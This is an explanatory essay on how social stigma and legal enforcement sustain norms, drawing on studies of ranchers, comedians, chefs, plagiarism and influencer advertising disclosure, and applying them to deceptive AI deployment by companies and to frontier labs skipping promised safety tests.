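# Social stigma and legal enforcement as ways to set norms for AI deployment

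## What are stigma and legal enforcement, and how does each change behaviour?

Social stigma and legal enforcement are two ways of holding people and companies to a rule. Under stigma, other people think worse of an offender and avoid them or deal with them on harder terms. Under legal enforcement, the state and its courts detect breaches and impose fines, injunctions, damages or prison sentences. A thief usually risks both. Someone who pushes into a cinema queue risks only the anger of the people behind them, while someone who gets a parking ticket has to pay a fine, but hardly anyone thinks worse of them.

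Scholars have studied how people enforce rules in settings as different as stray cattle disputes in rural California and the diamond trade in New York. The same question arises for artificial intelligence (AI). Some ways of deploying AI systems mislead or endanger people, and it is an open question which of them stigma can restrain and which need a law.

### Norms, habits and convictions

People usually disapprove when someone breaks a social norm. In *Diagnosing Norms*, the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri (2016) defines a social norm as a rule that people prefer to follow, provided they believe that most of the people who matter to them follow it and that most of those people think they ought to. People who lose either belief may stop complying, even if they still think the rule is a good one. This definition is narrower than the everyday one, in which a norm is whatever people commonly do.

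Unlike social norms, habits and personal moral convictions don't depend on what other people do. People put up umbrellas in the rain whatever their neighbours do, and someone who believes lying is wrong will, at least in principle, tell the truth even among liars. Because a norm and a conviction can produce the same behaviour, Bicchieri distinguishes them by the excuses people give when they deviate. Someone who keeps the larger share and pleads that "others are unfair too" was treating fairness as a norm, since a person with a conviction about fairness would consider other people's unfairness irrelevant.

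Bicchieri calls the people whose opinions influence a person their "reference network", and these people may live far away. She cites a Pakistani man who had lived in Milan for twenty years and killed his daughter there out of regard for the honour code of his home village. His Italian co-workers' opinions had no influence on him. A company's reference network may likewise consist more of investors, recruits and rivals than of the general public.

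Bicchieri noted in *The Rules We Live By* (2006) that people comply with norms for different reasons. Some accept that others may fairly expect it of them. Others comply only if somebody might punish them, and they will break a rule in private while endorsing it in public. She suggests that norms about private conduct may therefore outlast compliance with them, since nobody sees how many people have stopped complying, and may then decay very quickly once people find out. That would be a sudden case of norm erosion, in which people stop expecting a restraint they once took for granted.

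### From disapproval to stigma

Stigma is lasting disapproval that attaches to a person, a company or a practice and leads others to treat it worse. *A General Theory of Organizational Stigma*, by Devers, Dewett and colleagues, traces the idea to ancient Greece, where people burned or scarred a mark into someone to show low moral standing and warn others off. It defines organisational stigma as a label that leads a particular group, such as customers or investors, to see a deep-seated flaw in the organisation.

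They distinguish stigma from reputation. A firm's reputation rests on its own record, while a stigmatised firm is judged as a member of a despised category, such as tobacco producers. They argue that most stigmas on organisations come from conduct, such as a scandal, a restatement of earnings or a choice of industry. Observers think the firm could have avoided such conduct, so they blame the firm more harshly than they would for a misfortune.

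Stigma requires more than a label. Link's *On Stigma and its Public Health Implications* counts status loss and discrimination among its components and adds that somebody must exercise power for it to occur. This suggests that contempt does a company little harm when it comes from people the company never needs as customers, staff or voters.

### Six ways of paying for a breach

In *Creating and Enforcing Norms, with Special Reference to Sanctions* (1999), the US appeals judge Richard Posner and the economist Eric Rasmusen sorted the penalties for breaking a norm into six kinds. The examples below come from their paper.

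| Sanction | How it hurts | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic | The act brings its own loss, because it is out of step with what others do | A driver on the wrong side of the road hits another car |
| Guilt | The offender feels bad, whatever happens outside | A thief feels guilty though certain of escaping |
| Shame | The offender feels lowered in other people's eyes | A professor feels ashamed before colleagues after a publicised arrest, though none of them mentions it |
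| Informational | The act reveals something the offender would rather hide | A student in casual clothes at a job interview shows that he hardly wants the job |
| Bilateral-costly | One particular person punishes, at his or her own expense | A husband divorces his wife on discovering her adultery |
| Multilateral-costly | Many people punish, each at some expense | Neighbours stop inviting a divorced man to dinner |

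One act can trigger all six sanctions. Posner and Rasmusen imagine a drunk driver who hits a bus and kills a child. He has wrecked his car and feels guilty, his neighbours look down on him, his employer learns that he is an alcoholic, the child's parents condemn him, and the whole community shuns him.

Posner and Rasmusen's list of sanctions is wider than some definitions of a norm allow. Bicchieri treats driving on one side of the road as a convention rather than a social norm, since self-interest is enough to sustain it. Posner and Rasmusen also note that the legal scholar Robert Ellickson leaves automatic and informational sanctions out of his own scheme. The wider list is more useful for predicting behaviour, because an offender feels the loss whatever it is called.

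The burden on the punisher matters more. An employer who rejects a careless applicant avoids a bad hire, so she needs no further incentive. People do need one when punishing is a burden to them. Corsicans used to ostracise a man who failed to avenge an injury, so letting an offender off carried its own penalty. When punishment requires a little effort from many people, each is tempted to leave it to the others, though less so if they expect to keep dealing with one another. According to Posner and Rasmusen, shunning works for the Amish because they live in an isolated community that is hard to leave. A dirty look takes almost no effort, but it deters people only when they would gain little from breaking the norm.

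### Who does the punishing

Apart from the offender's own conscience, punishment has three sources. The first is diffuse disapproval, in which victims, customers and strangers each react as they see fit, without coordinating. The second is an organisation that imposes a private sanction, meaning a penalty under its own rules, as when a journal retracts an article or a platform removes a seller. The third is the state.

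Ellickson's *When Civil Society Uses an Iron Fist* illustrates the division with the case of Luis Suárez, a Uruguayan striker who bit an Italian defender on the shoulder during the 2014 World Cup in Brazil. Brazilian prosecutors brought no case, and the defender did not sue. Two years later, Ellickson found no evidence that opponents had taken revenge on the field. FIFA, football's world governing body, punished Suárez, although none of the four match officials had seen the bite. Within two days, its disciplinary committee banned him from FIFA-supervised matches for four months and from nine matches with his national team, and fined him 100,000 Swiss francs. He appealed within FIFA and then to the Court of Arbitration for Sport, which is not part of any state, and lost both appeals less than two months after the bite.

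People who describe a rule as "without enforcement" usually mean only that no court enforces it. Those who break it may still face gossip, lost contracts or a disciplinary committee. As Bicchieri allows, some norms survive without any sanction because people feel that others may rightly expect them to comply. It would be rash to rely on this where breaking the norm is profitable.

Private bodies do not take every case. Ellickson predicts that the American Law and Economics Association would decline to investigate a charge of plagiarism by one member against another and would leave the matter to academic gossip. He tentatively suggests that associations tend to police what they can police with fewer resources than anyone else. He concedes that an association can serve its members at the expense of outsiders, as cartels and guilds do. Courts tend to defer to the substance of rulings by leagues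 and condominium boards, but associations would be unlikely to flourish without a working legal system.

### What a penalty weighs

Shavell (2001), in *Law versus Morality as Regulators of Conduct*, compares law and morality partly by the magnitude and likelihood of their sanctions. The simplest way to combine the two quantities is to multiply them:

expected penalty = chance of detection × size of the loss

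The chance of detection, or detection rate, is the chance that somebody notices a breach and traces it to the person or company responsible.

Suppose a company is considering breaking a rule. The regulator catches one such breach in ten and fines the offender 1 million, so the expected fine is 0.10 × 1 million = 100,000. Customers find out about only 2% of breaches, but when they do, they withdraw business worth 50 million, so the expected loss is 0.02 × 50 million = 1 million. In this example, the expected loss from stigma is ten times the expected fine, even though customers discover breaches a fifth as often as the regulator does.

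If the breach would gain the company 400,000, the fine alone would not deter it, but the fear of losing customers would. If the gain is 3 million, even both penalties together (1.1 million) would not be enough. If the chance that customers find out falls to 0.2%, the threat of losing them deters the company no more than the fine does, and if they have nowhere else to go, it does not deter the company at all. Applying the comparison to a real practice therefore requires knowing who can see a breach, who will punish it, and how much the offender would lose from the punishment and gain from the breach.

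The formula assumes that offenders weigh risks rationally and expect to bear the loss themselves. A manager who plans to leave next year may ignore a one-in-fifty chance of disaster. The formula also leaves out guilt, which can deter people even when they would not be caught. Posner and Rasmusen model a young woman who could steal from an employer without any risk of discovery. The job is worth 40 to her, and her work is worth 50 to the employer. Theft would transfer 30 from the employer to her, leaving her with 70 minus whatever guilt she would feel. If that guilt is below 30, she will steal, so an employer who can judge her upbringing from references and school records will not hire her. If it is above 30, she will stay honest and get the job. Her conscience therefore makes her better off, and she never feels the guilt because she does not steal. Companies cannot feel guilt themselves,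 so it can affect what they do only through their staff.

### How the two instruments compare

Stigma can act sooner than legal enforcement because disapproval can begin within an hour of a breach becoming public, while a prosecutor must investigate first and may have no statute to apply. But nobody can amend a norm at will as a parliament amends a statute, a difficulty that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) entry stresses. A government can also set the date on which a legal rule changes. Sweden moved its traffic from the left side of the road to the right on 3 September 1967, and Bicchieri reports that the change went smoothly. A law may also have an expressive effect, changing behaviour through its message about right and wrong rather than its penalties, though Roy (2025), in *Can Laws Send the Right Message*, doubts that the conditions for this are common.

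Law is more precise than social norms because legislators write down what counts as an offence, whereas a norm often develops without an author and with unclear limits. Stigma is even less precise because it applies to whole categories, so a careful firm can be stigmatised for belonging to a disgraced industry.

A crowd cannot fit its punishment to the harm, as a court can with a fine, because each member decides alone and nobody adds up the total. Posner and Rasmusen partly defend harsh informal penalties. They argue that ostracism after a trivial breach may hurt the offender more than the breach hurt anyone else, but can still do some good if the breach reveals an unreliable partner. That defence holds only as far as the breach predicts unreliability, and a crowd has no procedure for checking this. A defendant in court can answer the charge and appeal, but the target of gossip gets no due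 process. Private bodies can offer it when they choose to, as when Suárez had two appeals without ever entering a state's court.

Stigma has the advantage over law across borders. A state's power to punish mostly ends at its border, while FIFA could exclude Suárez from matches around the world because 209 member associations played under its rules. Disapproval can spread throughout a reference network, but not to people who see nothing wrong with the act.

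### Two problems in AI

Deceptive AI deployment means using AI in a way that misleads people about whether they are dealing with a machine, or about who or what made something. A company might give its customer-service chatbot a human name and let callers believe they are talking to a person. A writer might sell generated text as his own, or a seller might fill a page with generated reviews from invented buyers. The gain from any one act is often small, which favours disapproval as a remedy, but the victim may never find out. People who admit to using AI may also lose others' trust or esteem. This loss is the disclosure penalty, and when it is large, it gives people a reason to hide their use of AI.

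Risky lab conduct involves far fewer actors. A frontier lab is a company that develops the most capable general-purpose AI models. Its conduct counts as risky here when it trains, releases or internally uses such a model without the tests, safeguards or publication that it promised or that its peers expect. Labs make many of these promises in a safety framework, a published statement of which model capabilities trigger which safeguards. Outsiders can read the framework but cannot watch the tests. Employees are best placed to notice when a lab skips a test, and skipping one may let the lab release its model before a rival does.

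## When does a norm hold without the law?

A social norm can survive without courts or fines if people expect to lose more by breaking it than they would gain. That loss is harder to add up than a fine because it is spread over time. A builder who cheats a customer may lose a little work every month for years as other people hear about it. To account for such gradual losses, game theorists, who study choices whose outcomes depend on what others choose, model group life as a series of rounds in which the same people keep meeting.

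### The arithmetic of repeated dealings

Suppose that good standing in a group brings each member work, favours and company worth v in every round. A member who breaks the norm gains g once. The other members find out with probability q, and if they do, they withhold v in every later round.

A future benefit is worth less than the same benefit now, partly because the relationship may end before it arrives. The discount factor d, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much less. If d is 0.9, then 10 units in the next round are worth 9 today, and 10 units in the round after that are worth 8.1. In today's terms, an offender who loses standing loses

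L = dv + d²v + d³v + …

Multiplying both sides by d gives dL = d²v + d³v + …, and subtracting this from the first line leaves L − dL = dv. So L = dv/(1 − d). The offender suffers this loss only if somebody notices, so a self-interested member will obey the norm when

g ≤ q × dv/(1 − d)

With v = 10 and d = 0.9, the loss is 9/0.1 = 90, and the expected loss is 90q. If a breach gains the offender 20, equal to two rounds of good standing, the norm holds only if the detection rate q is at least 20/90, or about 0.22. Catching one offender in four is therefore enough to deter the breach, but one in five is too few.

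The required detection rate rises quickly when the other numbers change.

| Change to the example | Loss if others find out | Detection rate needed |
|---|---|---|
| None (v = 10, d = 0.9, g = 20) | 90 | 22% |
| The breach gains 60 | 90 | 67% |
| Standing is worth only 5 a round | 45 | 44% |
| The future counts for less (d = 0.8) | 40 | 50% |
| The others forgive after three rounds | 24.4 | 82% |
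| The offender retires after two more rounds | 17.1 | Even certain detection is not enough |

The inequality takes it for granted that the others will punish. Once the punishers' side is added, a norm is most likely to hold without the law under six conditions:

- Other members can see a breach when it happens, or find traces of it later.
- They can tell who committed it.
- Members expect to meet again, and an offender cannot easily move to people who have not heard the story.
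- Punishing costs the punishers little.
- Members agree on what counts as a breach.
- The breach gains the offender little compared with years of good standing.

A group can make up for weakness on one condition with strength on another, because the terms multiply. If people value their standing enough, a small chance of losing it will deter them. But no detection rate will deter someone with no standing to lose. Posner and Rasmusen point out that many people feel neither guilt nor shame and do not mind ostracism, because nobody was offering them valuable dealings anyway. They also suspect that norms lose force as societies grow richer. People with more money buy more privacy, so neighbours and gossips learn less about them.

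### Ranchers, comedians and chefs

*Of Coase and Cattle* (Ellickson, 1986) examines how neighbours in Shasta County, California, settled disputes over stray cattle. The law varied within the county. In "open range", which covered most of the county, an owner generally owed nothing when his cattle wandered onto unfenced land and did damage. In "closed range", he had to pay even if he had been careful. The county's elected board had closed parts of the range dozens of times since 1945. If the law governed these disputes, people in the two kinds of district should have handled them differently.

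Ellickson held 73 interviews, most of them in the summer of 1982, with 28 landowners and with judges, lawyers, insurance adjusters and county officials. He did not pick the landowners at random, and he suspected a few of changing their stories to make themselves look better, so he compared their accounts with court files and aerial photographs. He found that open and closed range had the same norm that an owner is responsible for what his animals do. Neighbours put up with minor damage, telephoned the owner, and kept a rough mental account of who owed whom. One man lost $300 to $500 worth of hay to another's cattle and turned down replacement hay, partly because he preferred to have the other man in his debt. In most years nobody in the county sued over straying livestock. Some of the lawyers and adjusters knew less about the relevant law than the landowners did.

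Most of the six conditions held in Shasta County. Cattle are branded, so a victim can often tell who owns them. Some families had ranched there for generations, and neighbours depended on one another for water, fence repairs and the volunteer fire department. Gossip, the mildest punishment, took little effort. When gossip failed, people went further, so the norms rested partly on fear of illegal retaliation. Six landowners volunteered that they had threatened to kill trespassing animals, and Ellickson learned the identity of two people who had shot some, although killing them is a crime in California.

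Gossip did not work, however, on a rancher whom Ellickson calls Frank Ellis, who let his cattle roam and did not care what the owners of small plots nearby thought of him. They complained to the county's cattlemen's association, expecting him to value the respect of other big ranchers, but he was indifferent to that too. The association's president thought this was because Ellis had lived in the county for only about a decade. His neighbours then turned to courts and politicians. One sued him for $750, and Ellis, who had countersued, settled for $400 including legal fees, which his insurer paid. A county supervisor also threatened to back closing the range unless Ellis built three miles of fence.

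Stand-up comedians are less close-knit than ranchers. Perhaps 3,000 work in the United States, and many will never meet. Copyright law formally covers jokes, yet Oliar and Sprigman (2008), in *There's No Free Laugh (Anymore)*, found no copyright suits between rival comedians. They interviewed 19 working comics by telephone, about half of them drawn at random from a television channel's list, and they do not claim that the sample is representative. The comics said that lawsuits cost too much and that it is hard to prove a case against a thief who rewords a joke.

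Comedians catch joke thieves by watching each other perform. As many as eight or ten may appear on one bill, and they look out for their friends' material as well as their own. A comic who thinks another has stolen his joke usually confronts him in private, describes the similarities, and says how long he has been telling it. Most disputes end there, often because one of them agrees to drop the joke. If the dispute continues, the victim bad-mouths the thief to other comics and to the agents who book acts, and may refuse to appear on the same bill. One interviewee learned that another comic had performed ten minutes of his act word for word at a club in Akron, Ohio. He told the audience about the theft and performed the same ten minutes himself, and the club fired the other man.

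Oliar and Sprigman's interviewees also said that joke theft is more common on cruise ships and at corporate events, where other comedians are seldom in the audience. This is hearsay, but it is the closest thing in the study to a test of how the chance of detection affects joke theft, since the profession and its rule are the same there as elsewhere. The norm's history also suggests that detection matters. Until about 1960, American comedians took one another's jokes fairly freely. The norm grew stronger as comics began to write more personal material, which was more valuable to own, and as new technology made copying easier to monitor.

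They name four kinds of comedian whom a bad reputation may not deter, and the inequality explains each. A beginner has little standing to lose, someone about to retire has few rounds left, a misanthrope does not want his colleagues' company, and a star keeps getting work whatever his colleagues think. Club owners sometimes book a popular thief because he fills the room, and comics say that most of the audience does not care who wrote the jokes. Victims may also have to wait until theft becomes a habit before others will act. If each theft has a 10% chance of discovery, the chance of discovering at least one of ten is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. A community can therefore expose a habitual thief eventually, even if it could not deter the first theft.

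Recipes rarely qualify for a patent, and copyright does not cover a list of ingredients, but Fauchart and von Hippel (2008), in *Norms-Based Intellectual Property Systems*, found that leading French chefs recognise three rules. A chef must not copy a colleague's recipe exactly, must not pass on a colleague's secrets without permission, and must credit the person who created a dish. Punishing a chef who breaks these rules takes particularly little effort. The researchers identified the rules by interviewing ten chefs, seven of whom had Michelin stars. They then sent questionnaires to 485 chefs recognised by the Michelin guide and got 94 usable replies.

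Fauchart and von Hippel tested whether chefs enforced the rules by asking each chef about the last colleague they had given recipe information to and the last one they had refused. Chefs were more likely to have refused a colleague they expected to copy the recipe exactly or withhold credit. The result for colleagues they expected to pass on secrets was weaker and narrowly missed the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. The researchers admit that some chefs may have refused first and come up with the bad opinion afterwards.

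Such a refusal protects the refuser's own secret, so it requires no public spirit. Other punishments do, and to explain why people carry them out, Fauchart and von Hippel cite the game theorists Bendor and Swistak. In their analysis, a norm remains stable only if third parties also punish offenders, and if everyone punishes those who fail to join in. This demanding requirement is easier to meet when punishing means declining to answer a telephone call than when it means giving up a good customer.

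None of these studies can show how often groups succeed in policing themselves. Fauchart and von Hippel picked chefs because recipes matter to them and the law barely protects recipes, and researchers rarely study trades in which everyone steals without consequence. The cases are better evidence about which conditions matter, especially when a norm weakens within a group that otherwise follows it.

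### Plagiarism and copyright

Plagiarism means presenting someone else's words or ideas as one's own. Nearly everyone who writes for a degree or a living has heard that it is wrong, so the norm covers far more people than the comedians' rule does, and most of them are strangers to one another.

Plagiarism differs from copyright infringement, though people often confuse them. In Salon's *What is plagiarism?* (2012), the Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain explains that the plagiarist's offence is lying about having copied, whereas American copyright law concerns the copying itself. A publisher who prints a living novelist's book without permission, but with her name on the cover, infringes her copyright without plagiarising. A student who hands in three pages of Darwin as her own is plagiarising, but she infringes no copyright because Darwin's has expired. Frye explains in *Plagiarism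 is Not a Crime* that the norm against plagiarism also requires credit for facts and ideas, not just wording, while copyright law leaves facts and ideas free for anyone to use.

Courts seldom hear about plagiarism, partly because a plaintiff has to fit the complaint into copyright law or fraud, and a stolen idea fits neither easily. A scholar whose paragraph turns up in a rival's article has also usually lost credit rather than income, so a court has little to award. Individual cases are often both trivial and hard to prove. Posner and Rasmusen argue that norms do better than law where either problem makes police and trials not worth their cost.

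Lemley and Ouellette, in *Plagiarism, Copyright, and AI*, defend the gap in the law. They treat copyright infringement, plagiarism and poor scholarship, such as failing to check a claim, as separate harms that call for different remedies, and they see sound reasons for copyright law not to punish everyone who benefits from another's work. The gap doesn't seem to make writers take the rule against plagiarism lightly. Green (2002), in *Plagiarism, Norms, and the Limits of Theft Law*, finds it paradoxical that writers call plagiarism "theft" and treat the rule almost as law, though it mostly isn't law, while people regard many actual intellectual property laws as illegitimate and not binding on them.

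### Who punishes plagiarists

Universities can fail or suspend students who plagiarize, or revoke their degrees. Journals retract articles, and employers dismiss writers or decline to hire them. Readers often discover the copying, and although they can do little to a plagiarist directly, they stop trusting him. Frye (2026), in *Aspirational Attribution*, calls plagiarism "the only capital scholarly offense" and says that academics will forgive almost anything else. This is an exaggeration for students, since many first offenders only fail the assignment. It is closer to the truth for professors, because almost everything they have earned, from their posts to their invitations, depends on others believing that their work is their own.

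Karl-Theodor zu Guttenberg, then Germany's defence minister, faced several of these punishers within a few weeks in 2011. Volunteers compared his doctoral thesis with published texts and listed the copied passages on a public website. The University of Bayreuth revoked his doctorate, which he had held for about four years, and he resigned from the government. Few people read most theses closely, and his drew many investigators only after he became famous.

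Software has since made that kind of comparison routine. A text-matching program breaks an essay or manuscript into short strings of words, searches for them in a database of web pages, articles and earlier student papers, and marks the overlaps. A person still has to decide whether an overlap is a quotation, a stock phrase or a theft. Suppose a teacher used to catch one copied essay in twenty. With the numbers used earlier, the student's expected loss was 90 × 0.05 = 4.5, far below the gain of 20. If the program raises the detection rate to 80%, the expected loss rises to 72, which is more than the student gains by copying.

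These figures are invented, and the effect they illustrate applies only to copied wording. The program finds no match when a student thoroughly rewords someone else's argument, pays somebody to write a new essay, or has an AI model generate one. The detection rate for those methods barely changes, so a student determined to cheat has a reason to switch to them. A fall in copied text therefore does not prove an equal fall in dishonesty.

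### Honour codes and hidden cheating

The best-known surveys of student cheating come from the management scholars Donald McCabe and Linda Treviño. In the early 1990s they asked more than 6,000 students at 31 American colleges about their own cheating. Some of the colleges had honour codes, under which students typically pledge not to cheat, sit examinations without an invigilator, and help to judge classmates accused of cheating. Students at those colleges reported less cheating. How much students thought others cheated predicted their own behaviour better than the other factors the researchers compared, including how severe students expected the penalties to be.

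That fits Bicchieri's definition of a social norm, since people who believe that everyone else cheats have lost one of their two reasons to comply. The evidence is limited, because honest students may prefer colleges with honour codes, and cheats may exaggerate how common cheating is to excuse themselves. Still, the lower figures are hard to explain by fear of teachers alone, because an examination without an invigilator ought to make cheating easier. Either classmates watch each other or students value the pledge for its own sake, and a survey like this cannot easily separate the two.

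Cheating is nevertheless common. In McCabe's surveys over the following two decades, a majority of undergraduates admitted to at least one form of it, ranging from copying a few sentences without a citation to handing in another person's paper. Few of the six conditions hold for students. One busy teacher may be the only reader of an essay, and the course ends in a few months. Classmates lose little from the offence unless the teacher marks on a curve, and they risk a friendship by reporting it. When a published scholar plagiarises, by contrast, the evidence stays in print for decades, where the people best able to recognise it can read it.

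Nobody minds when politicians present a speech by an aide as their own, or when celebrities do the same with a memoir that a professional wrote. Even comedians, who are strict about theft, accept this if the performer has paid for the joke. Oliar and Sprigman found that a comic who buys a joke owns it completely, even if the agreement is only oral, and that the writer may not perform it again. One comic told them that his writers could say they worked for him but not which jokes they had written.

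Jotwell, a website where legal scholars review one another's work, describes two interests behind the norm against plagiarism. Authors want credit for what they create, and readers want to know whose work they are reading. Ghostwriting harms only the readers, because the real author has willingly sold the credit. Comedians enforce the norm to protect authors, so they don't object to bought jokes. A teacher enforces it as a reader who needs to know what the student can do, so a bought essay is a serious offence even if its author sold it willingly. The same act can therefore be acceptable or disgraceful depending on who punishes it and what they stand to lose.

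The norm against plagiarism holds well when people with long careers publish work copied from recognisable sources. Elsewhere it works unevenly. Some people comply even when they are unlikely to be caught, as the honour-code results suggest, but many do not, and the norm does little to prevent hidden arrangements that suit both parties. The number of exposed plagiarists doesn't show how many remain undetected, since a low count could mean that people are honest or that they have become harder to catch.

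### Is informal punishment fair?

Critics object that informal punishment is arbitrary and falls hardest on people with the least power. The comedians' system has no neutral person to establish the facts and no appeal. One comic told Oliar and Sprigman that a widely publicised accusation had badly damaged other comics' respect for him, although he had a tape of himself performing the joke earlier. A British comedian publicly accused a colleague of stealing a gag, then apologised, conceding that the other man might have thought of it independently. Even a star can suffer for longer than the offence deserves. Robin Williams, who said he had used other people's lines only by accident, told an interviewer in 1992 that he avoided comedy clubs because he was tired of the accusation.

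An experiment with Italian chefs puts numbers on the objection. Todesco's *Crime and Punishment in Gourmet Cuisine Kitchens* describes how Giada Di Stefano, Andrew King and Gianmario Verona interviewed 23 chefs, then sent invented scenarios to every chef in the Italian Michelin guide and received 534 complete responses. The chefs were 17.2% less likely to punish an offender with a high reputation and 18.4% more likely to punish one who worked nearby and so competed with them, though neither fact affects how bad the breach was. They also worried that colleagues would see the punishment itself as bad behaviour, which makes it risky to act against anyone popular.

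Members may also write the rules to suit themselves. Frye (2020) argues in *Plagiarize This Paper* that academics use the norm against plagiarism to own ideas that copyright law deliberately leaves free. The comedians' rule also goes further than copyright, because it protects fairly general premises and never expires. Newcomers have to work around these claims even though they had no say in them.

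Defenders can reply that courts serve the weak no better. Most of the comics in Oliar and Sprigman's study thought they couldn't afford a lawsuit, while confronting a rival after the show costs nothing. A norm can also give a junior person a claim she would otherwise lack. Jotwell gives the example of a young academic whose senior colleague takes her ideas and might have the power to get away with it. And high standing does not always protect an offender. *Strategic Exploitation by Higher-Status People Incurs Harsher Third-Party Punishment* reports that observers punished high-status people more harshly if they had publicly endorsed cooperation before breaking the rules. Observers did not punish low-status people more harshly for the same hypocrisy.

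The point about cost is persuasive. The point about status is less so, because a young comic or cook may need the offender's goodwill to get his next job, whereas an outside observer can be severe without that risk. Neither point helps someone whom the crowd has wrongly accused, and who may need the law to provide the hearing that the crowd did not. Posner and Rasmusen justify defamation suits as a way to correct false accusations when the informal penalty is severe. They add that the damages should not be too high, or people who are unsure of the details will stop gossiping, and gossip is how a group learns whom to punish.

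## Why was disgrace not enough against hidden advertising and doping?

Most people disapprove of hidden advertising and doping, yet both are common. In hidden advertising, a company pays someone to recommend a product, and the audience mistakes the recommendation for an honest opinion. Athletes dope when they use drugs or methods that their sport bans, such as steroids or transfusions of their own stored blood. Both practices also break formal rules, but weak enforcement has left deterrence largely to disgrace. For years the authorities seldom applied the advertising rules to social media, and drug tests catch only a small fraction of the doping that athletes admit to in anonymous surveys.

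### The duty to disclose a paid recommendation

Influencers build an audience on social media and earn money by promoting products to it. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a general ban on deceptive business practices that applies to them. Under the FTC's endorsement guides, people who recommend a product must disclose any connection with the seller that could change how much weight the audience gives their opinion, unless the audience would expect the connection anyway. Such connections include fees and free holidays. The guides are not themselves law, so the FTC still has to show that a particular post was deceptive.

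*How Much Influencer Marketing is Undisclosed?* (Ershov, He and Seiler, 2025) describes how the American guidance tightened. In December 2015 the FTC clarified that the existing advertising rules covered social media. In 2017 it sent reminders to 90 prominent influencers and marketers, and in 2019 it told influencers to put a label such as #ad at the start of a post. Enforcement stayed light. The FTC learned of breaches mainly from complaints and had never fined an influencer. The only brand that had paid a penalty, the tea and skincare company Teami, paid $1 million, roughly the price of four celebrity posts.

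The European Union's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 forbids traders to mislead consumers by leaving out important facts, including the commercial purpose of a message. The directive is hard to apply to influencers. Ershov and Mitchell (2021) point out in *The Effects of Advertising Disclosure Regulations on Social Media* that someone who posts pictures of her own travels is not obviously a trader, even if a hotel gave her the room.

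### How often influencers comply

The European Commission and the consumer authorities of 22 member states, Norway and Iceland checked the posts of 576 influencers and published the results in February 2024. *Investigation of the Commission and consumer authorities*, a notice from ICPEN, an international network of consumer agencies, reports that 97% posted commercial content but only 20% systematically labelled it as advertising. The Fashion Law, a legal news site, reports that 82 of the influencers had more than a million followers.

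An influencer who labels nine advertisements out of ten still fails to disclose "systematically", so the sweep does not show that influencers hide 80% of their advertisements. Many influencers disclosed only partially. The law firm Lewis Silkin notes that 38% did not use the platforms' disclosure labels, and that 16% wrote "collaboration", which the authorities considered inadequate. Only 34% of profiles showed the disclosure without requiring the reader to click "read more" or scroll. The authorities then planned to investigate more than 300 of the influencers, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Influencers face probes after EU-wide sweep* (2024).

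To estimate the share of advertisements that influencers hide, Ershov, He and Seiler collected more than 100 million Twitter posts from 2014 to 2021 that mentioned any of 268 brands. About 773,000 carried a label such as #ad. They then trained a program to find hidden advertisements among the rest by their wording, using labelled advertisements as examples of sales language ("use code", "limited edition") and posts containing everyday phrases such as "laugh out loud" as examples of ordinary talk.

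The program makes mistakes, so the researchers corrected for them. On posts they had set aside for checking, it recognised 91.8% of the ordinary posts as ordinary, but it also took 10.8% of the advertisements for ordinary posts. When they ran it on the remaining unlabelled posts, it classed 76% as ordinary. If x is the true share of ordinary posts, then

0.918x + 0.108(1 − x) = 0.760

which gives x = 0.652/0.810, or about 0.80. Roughly a fifth of these posts were therefore advertisements. Over the whole collection, that makes about 19 million hidden advertisements against 773,000 labelled ones, so 96% of the advertising was hidden.

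The figure depends on hidden advertisements sounding like open ones, so unpaid fans who pass on a discount code could inflate it. But Ershov and colleagues still got 82% in a more cautious version that used a random mix of unlabelled posts as examples of ordinary talk. Tighter guidance made little difference. The average brand's hidden share fell from 98.4% in 2014 to 94.4% in 2021, and only nine of the 268 brands clearly moved their labels towards the front of the post after the FTC asked for this. Those nine, mostly older companies such as Disney and Best Buy, also began to label far more of their advertisements.

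Smaller studies have similar findings. *Influencer Self-Disclosure Practices on Instagram* (2024) examined more than a million posts by 400 influencers in Brazil, Germany, the Netherlands and the United States. According to Ershov and colleagues, the study's rate of hidden advertising among the 100 Americans was 88%.

### What enforcement did in Germany

In October 2016, Germany's state media authorities announced that existing advertising law covered influencers and explained how to label a post. Fines followed in 2017, including one of more than €10,000 for a fitness YouTuber who had not labelled a video. Spain took no such steps, so Ershov and Mitchell compared the two countries to test what happens when authorities begin to apply an old rule.

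The researchers picked about 600 German and 600 Spanish influencers from a random sample of 12,000 on Instagram, matching the two groups by subject, starting year and popularity before enforcement changed in Germany. They then compared how the groups' posts changed between 2014 and 2019. If posts in both countries would otherwise have changed in parallel, the effect of enforcement is the change in Germany minus the change in Spain.

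Before the change, influencers labelled about 5% of their posts as advertising, and enforcement raised that share by 9 percentage points. But total advertising also grew, by 12% according to the published version, Ershov and Mitchell (2025). The share of unlabelled posts that were hidden advertisements rose too, by about 2 percentage points on most of the paper's measures. Likes and comments fell.

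One explanation is that labelling some advertisements makes the remaining hidden ones more believable. Suppose 30 of an influencer's 100 posts are paid and none is labelled. A follower who knows this will think any given post has a 70% chance of being sincere. If enforcement leads the influencer to label 15 of the paid posts, 70 of the 85 unlabelled posts are sincere, so the chance for an unlabelled post rises to 82%. In line with this, Ershov and Mitchell found that hidden advertisements gained likes relative to sincere posts.

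Their evidence on labels is stronger than their evidence on hidden advertisements, because they could count labels directly but had to infer hidden advertisements from the text, without the pictures. Their programs were only moderately good at this, scoring between 0.62 and 0.70, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfection 1. The result also doesn't show that enforcement failed. Ershov and colleagues report that German influencers under the stricter regime left 40% to 60% of their advertisements unlabelled. That is a lot, but well below the rates in the American and Twitter studies, though the methods differ too much for an exact comparison.

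### Why followers seldom punish

Followers cannot see whether someone was paid for a post. When Ershov and colleagues showed Twitter users advertisements with their labels removed, 34% failed to recognise them as advertising. The majority guessed correctly, but a guess is a poor basis for an accusation, since some people praise products without being paid.

The people who know about the payment are mostly the influencer and the brand, who both gain if the advertisement passes for an opinion. Social media companies could look for hidden advertisements, but Ershov and colleagues found that the companies had not faced liability for these or searched for them systematically. Rival influencers might suspect the truth, but many of them also hide payments.

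Followers also have little they can withhold from an influencer who hides advertising. In Rotman Insights Hub's *When ad transparency backfires*, Mitchell observes that customers can usually punish a dishonest business by taking their money elsewhere, whereas followers give an influencer only their attention. An offended follower can leave, but the influencer will hardly notice unless thousands leave at the same time, and the next advertiser may never learn why they left.

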